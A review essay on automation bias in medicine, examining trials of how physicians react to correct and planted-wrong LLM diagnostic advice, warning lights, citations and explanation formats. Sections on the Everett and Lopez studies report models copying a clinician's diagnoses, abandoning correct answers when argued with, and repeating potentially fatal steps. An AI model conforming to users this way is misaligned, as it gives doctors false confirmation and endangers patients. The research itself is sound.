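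Other studies of labels had mixed results. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports that internal medicine faculty followed advice at nearly identical rates whether they thought it came from an AI or a specialist. But *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up to the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, used only correct advice and found that physicians were more accurate when they believed it came from an AI. The palliative care professionals in the trial by Bruun and colleagues also moved further towards an estimate when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The label therefore sometimes matters, but none of these studies shows that physicians are worse at catching a wrong diagnosis when they think a machine suggested it.

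How serious this problem is depends on what automation bias means. If it means any unchecked acceptance of a machine's output, physicians can show it even if they would treat a colleague's advice the same way. The trial by Qazi and colleagues cannot establish automation bias in the narrower sense of a special deference to machines. The distinction makes no difference to the patient with myasthenia gravis, but it matters for the choice of remedy, because teaching physicians that AI is fallible will help less if they accept wrong advice from everyone.

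A physician who believed in the invented electromyogram was misled about the facts of the case as well as their interpretation. Physicians routinely accept a colleague's report of a test result without seeing the result themselves, and hospitals depend on this. Physicians in the trial could have noticed that the vignette contained no such test, but missing an invented fact is a different mistake from accepting a bad argument about real ones. A trial that planted invented facts and bad arguments separately could show which kind of error physicians miss more often.

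### Training physicians to question the AI

Physicians in the trial showed a large automation bias effect even after 20 hours of AI literacy training, which included practice in evaluating a chatbot's answers. Every physician had taken the course, so, as Bihorac points out, there is no way to tell how much it helped. For the same reason, the trial cannot show that the training made no difference to automation bias, as Ashoo (2026) writes in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*

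The earlier trial has the same limitation. Qazi's talk summary credits a "structured AI literacy intervention" with the gain of 27.5 points, but both groups in that trial had received the training, and only their access to GPT-4o differed. An American trial suggests that access alone may not be enough. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues found that giving physicians an LLM did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. Training might explain why the Pakistani physicians gained so much more, but so might differences in the vignettes or in how well the physicians did without AI.

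A direct test would randomly assign physicians to training or no training and give both groups the same mixture of correct and wrong advice. It would also need to measure under-reliance, because the training could make physicians suspicious of correct advice too. In the earlier Pakistani trial, GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians using it, so on average they would have done better to accept its answers more often.

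However, physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the AI seemed to have missed. Training would be most useful if it taught physicians to recognise such cases, which is harder than teaching them to be sceptical in general.

American medical students had trouble with this too. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), Hayden, Blanco and colleagues gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, and then a diagnostic case. The students ranked their differential diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. They also rated how much the AI had influenced their reasoning.

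Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and did not change for the other 94. Students with the weakest first answers gained most, but they also had the most room to improve. Some of the improvement may have come from having a second try, because there was no group that reconsidered the case without a chatbot.

Both the students whose accuracy improved and those whose accuracy worsened gave the AI higher influence ratings than students whose accuracy did not change. Hayden and colleagues infer that students could not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful, and call this consistent with automation bias. But the students rated only how much the AI influenced them, so someone who changed their ranking because of the chatbot should have given a high rating whether the change helped or hurt. The 26 harmful changes are more informative than the ratings, although the published summary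 does not give the number that followed wrong advice from the chatbot.

### Warning lights beside the advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues reported a trial of a different remedy. They put warnings next to the recommendations instead of relying on physicians to remember their training. A nudge is a change to how people see a choice that leaves all the options open.

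All 72 physicians had received training in AI. They worked through six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT, now running on GPT-5.1. This time, both groups saw planted errors in the recommendations for three of the vignettes. One group saw the recommendations alone, and the other also saw two warnings.

Physicians saw the first warning, ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, at the top of the panel when they opened it. The researchers wanted physicians to begin with a realistic idea of how often the chatbot is wrong. The second warning was a rating of the individual recommendation, shown as a number and a red, orange or green light. Three LLMs from different developers each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour.

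The trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva gives the rules for the colours:

| Average confidence of the three models | Light |
|---|---|
| Below ChatGPT's accuracy on medical tests | Red |
| Above that accuracy but below 100% | Orange |
| 100% | Green |

If ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests was 85%, confidence ratings of 60%, 70% and 80% from the three models for a recommendation would average 70% and produce a red light. Ratings of 90%, 95% and 100% would produce an orange light. A green light required a rating of 100% from all three models, and even then a standard safety warning stayed on the screen.

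The registered plan named the three models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. One of them had therefore written the original recommendations, though it also rated the researchers' altered versions.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the entire gain came from the three vignettes with planted errors, it was about 15 points on each, roughly half of the 28 points that physicians may have lost to wrong advice in the first trial. But doubling the ends of the confidence interval gives a range of about 3 to 28 points, so the warnings may have recovered almost none of such a loss or nearly all of it. The two trials also used different versions of ChatGPT.

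### Better scrutiny or a second opinion from other models

The warnings could have raised the scores by making physicians examine the recommendations more carefully. Or physicians could have just followed the lights, discarding any advice with a red light and accepting the rest without much thought. In that case, they would have moved their reliance from ChatGPT to the models behind the lights.

A physician who sees a red light beside "ALS" and rejects that diagnosis still has to work out that the patient has myasthenia gravis and give reasons for it. If a warning alone raised the scores, some physicians without one probably had the knowledge or reference sources to do better and failed to use them. This is fairly good evidence of automation bias in the group without warnings, and it does not depend on how physicians would have treated a colleague's advice.

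The overall gain cannot show which explanation is right. The cases where the light was misleading would be the most informative. If the warnings improved scrutiny in general, physicians should have caught more planted errors even when the light was orange or green. If physicians were mostly following the lights, they should have done no better in those cases than physicians without warnings, and perhaps worse, since a green light beside a wrong diagnosis is another reason to accept it.

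The researchers planned to compare the colours' effects, but the trial's abstract reports only the combined result. It also does not give separate results for the altered and unaltered vignettes. An orange or red light on an unaltered vignette could have led physicians to reject good advice. The score covers all six vignettes, so any such losses were smaller than the gains elsewhere.

The trial also tested the two warnings together. Only the lights gave information about a particular case, so a group that saw only ChatGPT's general accuracy would show whether a reminder that the chatbot makes mistakes is enough. Another group could see lights that were wrong in some vignettes. If those physicians accepted wrong advice with a green light and rejected correct advice with a red one, the lights would be a new source of automation bias.

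If the lights reliably identify wrong advice, it may not matter much to a hospital whether physicians think harder or just follow them. But the planted errors were probably easier for the models to detect than ChatGPT's own mistakes would be. The researchers had inserted them into recommendations that ChatGPT had written differently, and an invented test result conflicts with the vignette. When a chatbot misdiagnoses a difficult case on its own, other LLMs trained on much of the same medical literature may also rate its answer as correct, and the physician would then see a reassuring light beside a wrong diagnosis.

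## Whether the doctor or the AI gives the first opinion

A doctor builds a differential diagnosis by listing possible conditions, weighing the findings for and against each one, and choosing tests to tell them apart. Goh and colleagues had physicians write down these steps in their trial of GPT-4, and Qazi and colleagues used much the same form in their planted-error trial. AI advice can reach a doctor before any of this is written down, or after the doctor already has a list.

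The order matters because of anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one saw or thought of first. A doctor who reads the AI's list of possible diagnoses first may anchor on it, while one who writes a list first may anchor on that and dismiss a correct suggestion from the AI. Either can lead to premature closure, which means accepting a diagnosis before ruling out the alternatives. For example, a doctor who settles early on acid reflux may never order the test that would reveal a heart attack.

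### What access to GPT-4 changed

In late 2023, Goh and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. Physicians with GPT-4 scored only slightly higher than those without it, with a median of 76% against 74%, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The doctors may have anchored on their own first lists and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. They may also have written poor prompts. Sánchez points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

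GPT-4 helped more in a second trial by Goh's team, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), on choosing tests and treatments. The 92 physicians received information about each patient in stages. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, those without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. Physicians using GPT-4 spent about two minutes more per case. The graders did not deduct points for wrong answers, so a physician who followed a bad suggestion lost points only if it displaced a good one. In a separate check, the researchers judged that about 8% of answers in each group could cause severe harm.

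Neither trial controlled when physicians consulted the chatbot, but Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) did in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*. They showed 50 physicians a video of an actor describing chest discomfort after a walk, and had them answer four multiple-choice questions before seeing GPT-4's advice. After they saw the advice, accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians whose video showed a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those whose video showed a Black female patient. So physicians can change their minds after committing to an answer, at least on multiple-choice questions where the advice is good.

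ChatGPT could have given bad advice, though. When first asked what to do with the patient, only 12% of physicians chose the right answer, which was aspirin and the emergency department, while 62% wanted a stress test within two or three days. When the researchers repeated their prompts in May 2024, a newer version of ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test too, which would have confirmed those physicians' mistake.

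### A trial of both orders

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders directly. They recruited 70 American physicians, 39 still in specialist training and 31 fully trained, and used the same six vignettes as the first GPT-4 trial. They also gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to analyse the case independently, compare its conclusions with the physician's, criticise both and invite discussion.

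In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the AI and read its analysis before answering. In the doctor-first group, 43 physicians answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its response, and revised their answers or kept them.

Two graders scored each case out of 19 without knowing which group it came from. Fifteen points were for the three diagnoses and the evidence for and against them. The other four were for the final diagnosis and next steps.

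| | Cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor-first group, before seeing the AI | 146 | 75% |
| Doctor-first group, after seeing the AI | 146 | 82% |
| AI-first group | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% |

The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, close to the AI's median score of 89.5%. Neither group outscored the AI, which is a common result. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of this kind and found that clinicians with AI did not always do better than the AI alone.

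The 75% for conventional resources is the score of the doctor-first group's initial answers, not of a separate group of physicians. Some of the doctor-first group's improvement to 82% could therefore have come from looking at the case a second time, even without an AI. These physicians also knew they would get a second look, so they may have put less effort into their first answers, which would make both gains over conventional resources look larger than they were.

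The AI-first group scored 3 percentage points higher than the doctor-first group, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the four points of the score given for the final diagnosis and next steps, the part that matters most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher. That difference was significant, but it was a secondary result with a wide confidence interval, from about 1 to 16 points.

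Reading the AI's analysis improved the doctor-first group's final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12 (8%). In 11 of those 12, the physician lost one point. Unlike Qazi and colleagues in their trials, Everett and colleagues did not plant errors, so the 12 cases occurred with an AI that was usually right. These cases cannot establish which order better protects physicians when the AI is wrong.

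The AI made some mistakes. In one conversation, it said a patient with a temperature of 37.6°C had a fever, although the usual threshold is 38°C. The physician noticed the error and pointed it out. Everett and colleagues left the question of how physicians react to such mistakes for future research.

Physicians did much better in this trial than in the one by Goh and colleagues, although the vignettes and scoring were the same and GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both. Everett and colleagues attribute the difference to the tailored instructions. However, every physician in their trial also had to give the AI the full case, and fewer of them were new to chatbots, which may explain part of the difference.

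### When the AI copies the doctor's list

In the doctor-first group, the AI was meant to ignore the physician's answers until it had finished its own analysis. While reading the transcripts, Everett and colleagues noticed that this analysis was often not independent. They checked this with 29 cases from each group, matched by vignette. The AI's list contained all three diagnoses from a physician's unaided list in 3% of cases when the AI had been given only the case, and in 48% when it had also been given the physician's answers.

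Doctors take a colleague's agreement as evidence that they are right, but it is good evidence only if the colleague reached the diagnosis independently. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 1,000 patients and gets 700 right. An independent AI is right 80% of the time, whether or not the doctor is, and when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong diagnosis a fifth of the time. The AI agrees with 560 of the doctor's correct diagnoses and only 12 of the wrong ones, so when the two agree, the diagnosis is correct 98% of the time.

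Now suppose the AI simply repeats the doctor's diagnosis in half of all cases. It then agrees with 630 correct diagnoses and 156 of the doctor's 300 wrong ones. When the two agree, the diagnosis is correct only 80% of the time, compared with 70% for the doctor alone. To the doctor, the AI's agreement looks the same as before.

In the trial, 97% of the doctor-first group said seeing the AI's recommendations increased their confidence in their differential. Some of that increase probably came from seeing the AI repeat their own diagnoses.

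Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied the copying in more detail. They ran 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* through 21 versions of eight AI models. Each model saw the case first on its own, then with either an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps or a list from a simulated clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis and proposed some harmful steps. The researchers told the models to do their own analysis even when they included a list.

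With the expert's list, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. That list contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could improve by copying it. With the mistaken list, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average. The drop varied widely between models. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while the most resistant version of Gemini 3 Pro had no drop. GPT-5's rate fell by 10.4 points when it answered without extended reasoning, but by no more than 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings.

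The models also repeated next steps that the mistaken clinician had suggested and that physicians had rated as potentially fatal. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of these steps at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11%.

Lopez and colleagues also had the simulated clinician argue with the models, which let them measure something like the two reliance rates, but with the AI receiving the advice. When GPT-4o had been wrong, it accepted every argument for the correct diagnosis, but it also gave up a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. More reasoning raised the rate at which GPT-5 kept a correct diagnosis from 54% to 94%, but lowered the rate at which it accepted a valid correction from 86% to 26%. An AI that resists a doctor's mistakes may therefore also resist the doctor's good arguments.

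These are not the newest models, and the exact rates will have changed. Doctors can reduce the problem with any model by leaving their own diagnosis out of the prompt, which Lopez and colleagues recommend for models that conform easily. If the doctor's view is already in the prompt, admitting doubt can help. Stating that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning restored the accuracy that GPT-5 had lost to the mistaken list, but did not reliably stop the model from repeating the most dangerous steps.

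### A wrong suggestion before the doctor has decided

Asking the AI first keeps its opinion independent of the doctor's, but the doctor may anchor on it. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested software that works in this order. The software underlines sentences in a child's medical records that match the official criteria for autism, counts the matches and suggests a diagnosis. The 21 participants, about half of whom had finished their medical training, each read four real cases, two with the software and two without. For each case, they decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation.

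Participants were right in 62.5% of decisions when the software's suggestion was correct and in 40.0% when it was wrong. This difference is weak evidence of automation bias, because the 40.0% represents four correct decisions out of ten, and one more would have made it 50%. Without the software, participants were right 66.7% of the time, so there is no sign that even the correct suggestions helped.

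The wrong suggestions also came from only two cases, which may have been hard for people too. In one, the software suggested that a child with autism did not have it. The researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism, yet only two of the six participants who saw the suggestion made the right decision. But only three of the six who read the case without the software were right, so the suggestion may have changed only one decision.

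Trainees made the wrong decision all four times the software was wrong. Fully trained clinicians made the right decision four out of six times when the software was wrong, but only nine out of 16 times when it was right. Leroy and colleagues interpret this as trainees trusting the software too much and experienced clinicians trusting it too little. The pattern was statistically significant and fits the mammography results, but the study needs repeating because it included only ten decisions in which the software was wrong. Participants were about equally confident when the software was right and when it was wrong.

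### Committing to an answer first

Doctors are often advised to decide on a diagnosis before looking at the AI's. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this advice with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's findings together with the X-ray. The other recorded its own findings before seeing the AI's and could then revise them.

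Radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. They rarely changed their answer after seeing that the AI disagreed. Committing first seems to have made them less open to advice in general, without making them better at telling good advice from bad. They also found the AI less useful. The extra step did not slow them down, and the order made little difference for life-threatening findings.

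Radiologists who had recorded their own answer first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. This is a drawback, because a disagreement means that the radiologist or the AI is wrong, which is a sensible reason to ask a colleague. Recording an answer may have made the radiologists surer of it, and so less likely to see a reason to ask.

People do not always hold on to a first answer this firmly. The physicians in the chest pain experiment revised theirs readily. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), emergency physicians read chest X-rays for a collapsed lung before seeing an AI's result. After the AI's alert, they decided to order a CT scan in about two-thirds of the subtle cases they had missed. All the alerts were correct, so the experiment could not show whether they would have acted as readily on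 a false one. Giving a first answer also does not always offer much protection. It made little difference to the Milan radiologists, and the pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues still moved about halfway from their own estimates towards the AI's.

If committing first does make clinicians less open to all advice, its value depends on who tends to be right:

diagnoses gained = (cases where only the doctor is right × rise in resistance) − (cases where only the AI is right × fall in adoption)

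Having the doctor commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's does not by itself raise accuracy, because the effect depends on which of them is right more often when they disagree. Suppose that in 100 cases, the doctor alone would be right and the AI wrong in 5, and the reverse would be true in 20. If committing first makes the doctor 20 percentage points less likely to follow the AI, whether it is right or wrong, it prevents one error and causes four. A doctor may still prefer to commit first if the error prevented is a missed heart attack and the four caused are minor. With a worse AI, for which the 5 and the 20 are reversed, committing first prevents four errors and causes one.

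This may be why the AI-first group did slightly better in the trial by Everett and colleagues, where the AI was more accurate than the physicians. The trial doesn't support the claim that committing first improves diagnosis, but it doesn't refute it either, because the confidence interval allows for a small advantage to the doctor-first group and the AI had already received that group's answers. Physicians in that group may have done slightly worse because they held on to their first ideas, or because the AI repeated those ideas instead of offering better ones.

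A doctor can commit first and still avoid the second problem by writing down a differential, giving the AI only the facts of the case, and then comparing the two lists. Neither group in the trial did this. The physicians who committed first had to show the AI their answers, and the others saw the AI's list before writing their own.

Even then, the AI's opinion would be less independent in a clinic than in an experiment. Researchers give both the doctor and the AI a finished vignette, with the history taken and the first tests done. In practice, the doctor decides what to ask, what to examine and what to write down. A doctor who settled on acid reflux in the first minute may not have asked whether the pain comes on with exercise, and an AI that receives only those notes has less evidence of a heart problem.

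## Explanations, citations and similar past cases

Doctors have to decide what to do when the AI's answer differs from their own, whichever came first. Many developers hope that showing the reasons for a recommendation will help, because a doctor can check them against the patient's findings and reject advice that doesn't fit. American regulation of decision support is based on the same idea.

But reasons also persuade, and a wrong diagnosis can come with convincing ones. Whether reasons improve judgement depends on the gap between how often doctors follow correct and wrong advice:

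gap = share of correct advice followed − share of wrong advice followed

Suppose doctors follow 60% of an AI's correct advice and 30% of its wrong advice, a gap of 30 percentage points. If an explanation raises these figures to 75% and 45%, doctors agree with the AI more often, but they are no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, because the gap hasn't widened.

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues, whose biased models made clinicians less accurate, also tested visual explanations of the models' predictions. In principle, these could expose a biased model, for instance by highlighting part of an image that has nothing to do with the disease. But Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) report in *AI CONSILIUM* that the explanations did not eliminate the loss of accuracy. They also describe a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which LLM-written explanations made physicians agree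 more often with the accompanying diagnoses, even though some of the explanations contained errors.

### Citations beside the answer

Citations let a doctor check an AI's answer against text the AI did not write. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested citations in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using CORA, a system they built. For each question, CORA searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and searches up to twice more if the first results are insufficient. An LLM then answers from the ten most relevant passages and lists the ones it used.

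The 46 physicians worked in dermatology and came from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with CORA's answer and its cited passages on screen. Before they could change their answer, they had to rate whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, and the researchers asked them to judge this separately from whether they thought CORA was right. CORA made the errors itself, and the study invitation did not mention them.

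Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over the 736 pairs of answers:

| | Correct with CORA | Wrong with CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alone | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong alone | 110 | 105 |

The physicians made almost five corrections for every harmful reversal, and 37 of the 46 improved. Overall, they adopted CORA's correct advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong. They resisted its wrong advice in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right, and gave up their correct answer in the other 35.4%. The gap between how often they switched to correct advice and how often they switched to wrong advice was therefore about 29 points. Among the people judging hotel reviews in Schemmer and colleagues' study, the same gap was less than 10 points.

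The counts imply that CORA was right about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have done better to accept all its answers. They kept a wrong answer 61 times when CORA had the correct one, and gave up a correct answer 17 times when CORA was wrong. They also changed a correct answer to a wrong one in six other cases, which Chanda and colleagues do not explain. If the published counts are complete, CORA had also given the correct answer in those six cases.

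The results differed greatly depending on whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians thought a passage supported a wrong answer from CORA, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases (65%). They switched to a correct answer that seemed supported not much more often, in 77% of cases. Once physicians had decided that a passage backed CORA, they were only slightly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

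It was reasonable to take a supportive citation seriously. Three physicians rated the citations for 192 of the questions, and CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found the citations supportive, compared with 65.8% when they did not. But these percentages imply that about 11 of CORA's 24 wrong answers on those questions came with a citation that most raters found supportive. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the evidence that settles the question.

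The study cannot establish that citations caused physicians to switch, because the physicians themselves judged which citations were supportive after seeing CORA's answer. Those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages generously, while those sure of their own answer may have read them critically. Some questions may also have had a tempting wrong option that both seemed to fit the passages and made physicians doubt their first answer. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference in resistance to wrong advice, but the numbers are small, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for resistance was 17% to 53% with perceived support and 79% to 100% without it.

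To find out whether citations cause the switching, researchers would have to control which citations accompany each answer. Chanda and colleagues propose pairing both correct and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, contradict it, or only share its topic, or with no passages.

A comparison group that saw the LLM's answers without citations would also show how much the citations contributed to the rise in accuracy, which may be very little. In a separate test on 2,207 questions, searching for sources made the LLM used in the study only 1.4 points more accurate. Physicians might have improved almost as much with its answer alone, and some of their improvement may have come from answering a second time.

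Doctors at work may also check citations less carefully than the physicians in this study, who had to rate every passage with the relevant sentences highlighted and the source names hidden. In a clinic, a doctor might see the name of a respected guideline and never open it. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which even random citations raised non-experts' trust in chatbot answers. The same concern applies to source links in AI-written chart summaries.

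### Step-by-step reasoning or a list of diagnoses

An LLM can also explain a diagnosis in its own words, and the form of the explanation may matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan, typing in the diagnosis instead of choosing from options.

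One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in.

| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy from no AI | Followed correct diagnosis | Followed wrong diagnosis |
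|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on list) | +2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. Its explanation could contain errors even when its diagnosis was right, and could be correct even when its diagnosis was wrong.

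Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot GPT-4's errors. The figures support this when the comparison is with the list, but not when it is with the short answer. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of those with a short answer. The reasoning mainly seems to have made them more willing to accept correct diagnoses. They accepted 94.0% of these when the reasoning contained errors and 90.8% when it didn't, which suggests that few checked each step.

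The result for the list is more surprising, because doctors write differential diagnoses to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. In one case, a 59-year-old woman with melanoma of the eye had a mass behind an eye that had been blind for years, and signs of cancer in her liver and spine. GPT-4's short answer and step-by-step reasoning both included melanoma, but its list left it out and gave metastatic carcinoma, three other conditions of the eye socket and sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so radiologists stop thinking of others. However, the correct diagnosis was further down the list in three of the seven cases where the first one was wrong.

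The comparison between formats is not entirely fair, because GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in each format. Radiologists may often have made the same misdiagnoses in the seven cases where GPT-4's list was wrong, even without seeing the list. The researchers could have checked this by recording the radiologists' diagnoses before showing them GPT-4's output, but they did not.

GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, so part of the 12.2-point gain came from better advice. In cases where its diagnosis and explanation were correct in all three formats or wrong in all three, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage in these cases. It did have a significant advantage in a statistical model that covered all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4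 was right, so the format may matter, but probably less than the main result suggests.

### Four ways to explain a skin diagnosis

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, avoided this problem by keeping the AI's predictions the same and changing only the display. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. It included 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians, who each judged 12 photographs of skin with and without the AI.

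One group saw only the prediction and the AI's confidence in it. The second also saw a heatmap of the image regions that had influenced the prediction, and the third saw similar images from other patients. The fourth read an explanation by GPT-4V, an LLM that can process images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the prediction, which a different AI had made, and asked for visible features that supported it, so GPT-4V gave reasons for wrong predictions as well as right ones. The similar images also favored the prediction whether or not it was right, because the software chose them from patients with the diagnosis the AI had predicted.

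Members of the public had to tell melanoma from harmless moles, and the AI was wrong on two of each person's 12 images. Their accuracy changed as follows:

| Display | Change when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

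Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. In one example, the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles are asymmetric too, which a person without medical training is unlikely to know.

More agreement can still raise accuracy if the AI is usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, the LLM explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If those rates held, the explanation would raise overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. The AI was right 83% of the time in this experiment, and people with the LLM explanation improved the most. But this calculation treats all errors alike, and a missed melanoma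 is much worse than an unnecessary visit to a doctor. Almost all of the improvement with AI came from recognising harmless moles, while melanoma detection hardly changed.

Physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph alone. With AI, the share whose first diagnosis was correct rose by 21.5 percentage points overall, by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with the LLM explanation. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). Wrong predictions barely changed physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that a clinician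 already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it.

The physicians' low scores make this conclusion doubtful. Without AI, their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not drop much. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. Members of the public were right 69.7% of the time without AI, on a question with two possible answers, so their accuracy could drop much more.

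Xu and colleagues also counted how many people were "deferential", meaning that they were right only on images where the AI was right. They found more of them among 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. But a physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each image would get two images wrong 78% of the time, and could be counted as deferential. The measure therefore depends heavily on how much dermatology people know, and medical students know less than physicians.

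LLM explanations may also have helped physicians by making their confidence correspond more closely to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI, and this benefit remained when the AI was wrong. A doctor who is less confident about wrong answers is more likely to ask a colleague or order another test, neither of which the experiment allowed. For members of the public, the explanations had the opposite effect when the AI was wrong.

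### What other doctors did for similar patients

The skin study used similar images to justify a prediction. Software can also retrieve past cases to show what other doctors did, without recommending an action. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) built such displays for sepsis treatment in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*.

The researchers used the records of 30,398 intensive care patients with suspected sepsis. They trained a model on half of these records by giving it damaged copies and having it restore the originals. In doing so, the model learned to represent each patient's condition as a set of numbers, with similar patients close together. For a new patient, the software finds the 100 closest matches and counts their treatments and outcomes. If more than 60 received the same treatment, the screen presents it as a consensus. If fewer than ten received a treatment the doctor is considering,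 the software gives no prediction for it.

Twenty-five doctors training in intensive care talked through their reasoning on four difficult cases, one without AI and three with different AI displays. Some displays showed earlier doctors' choices, and others showed the patient's unusual features, the risk of death or a direct recommendation.

Merely naming a treatment could change what doctors considered. In the case of a man in his 70s who needed more and more oxygen, all the AI displays mentioned diuretics, which remove excess fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw an AI display, 12 considered diuretics, and nine of those 12 chose to give them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered diuretics.

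Other doctors' choices could also lead participants to reject their own plans. One participant was inclined to stop fluids and give diuretics, then saw that "pretty much nobody did that" and began looking for alternatives. Seeing others' choices might protect a patient from an odd decision, but it could equally discourage a good one that few doctors had tried.

The display of unusual features led to more checking. For a woman with low blood pressure, it flagged a history of heart valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluids. But her notes described a recent heart scan with no sign of the disease. Four of the five doctors who saw the flag looked for further evidence and decided she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre, although the doctors who actually treated her had.

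Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether any of these changes improved the decisions, and the best treatment for such patients may be unknown. The study is therefore evidence that displays of past cases influence doctors, but not that they help doctors tell good advice from bad.

Past outcomes can also mislead. Suppose that among 100 similar patients, 40 received no drug to raise their blood pressure and four of them died, while 60 received one and 18 died. The death rates are 10% and 30%, so the display would make withholding the drug look safer. But doctors may have withheld it from patients who were already recovering, in which case the difference is weak evidence of the drug's effect. The software matches patients on what is in their records, and a doctor at the bedside may have noticed something missing from them.

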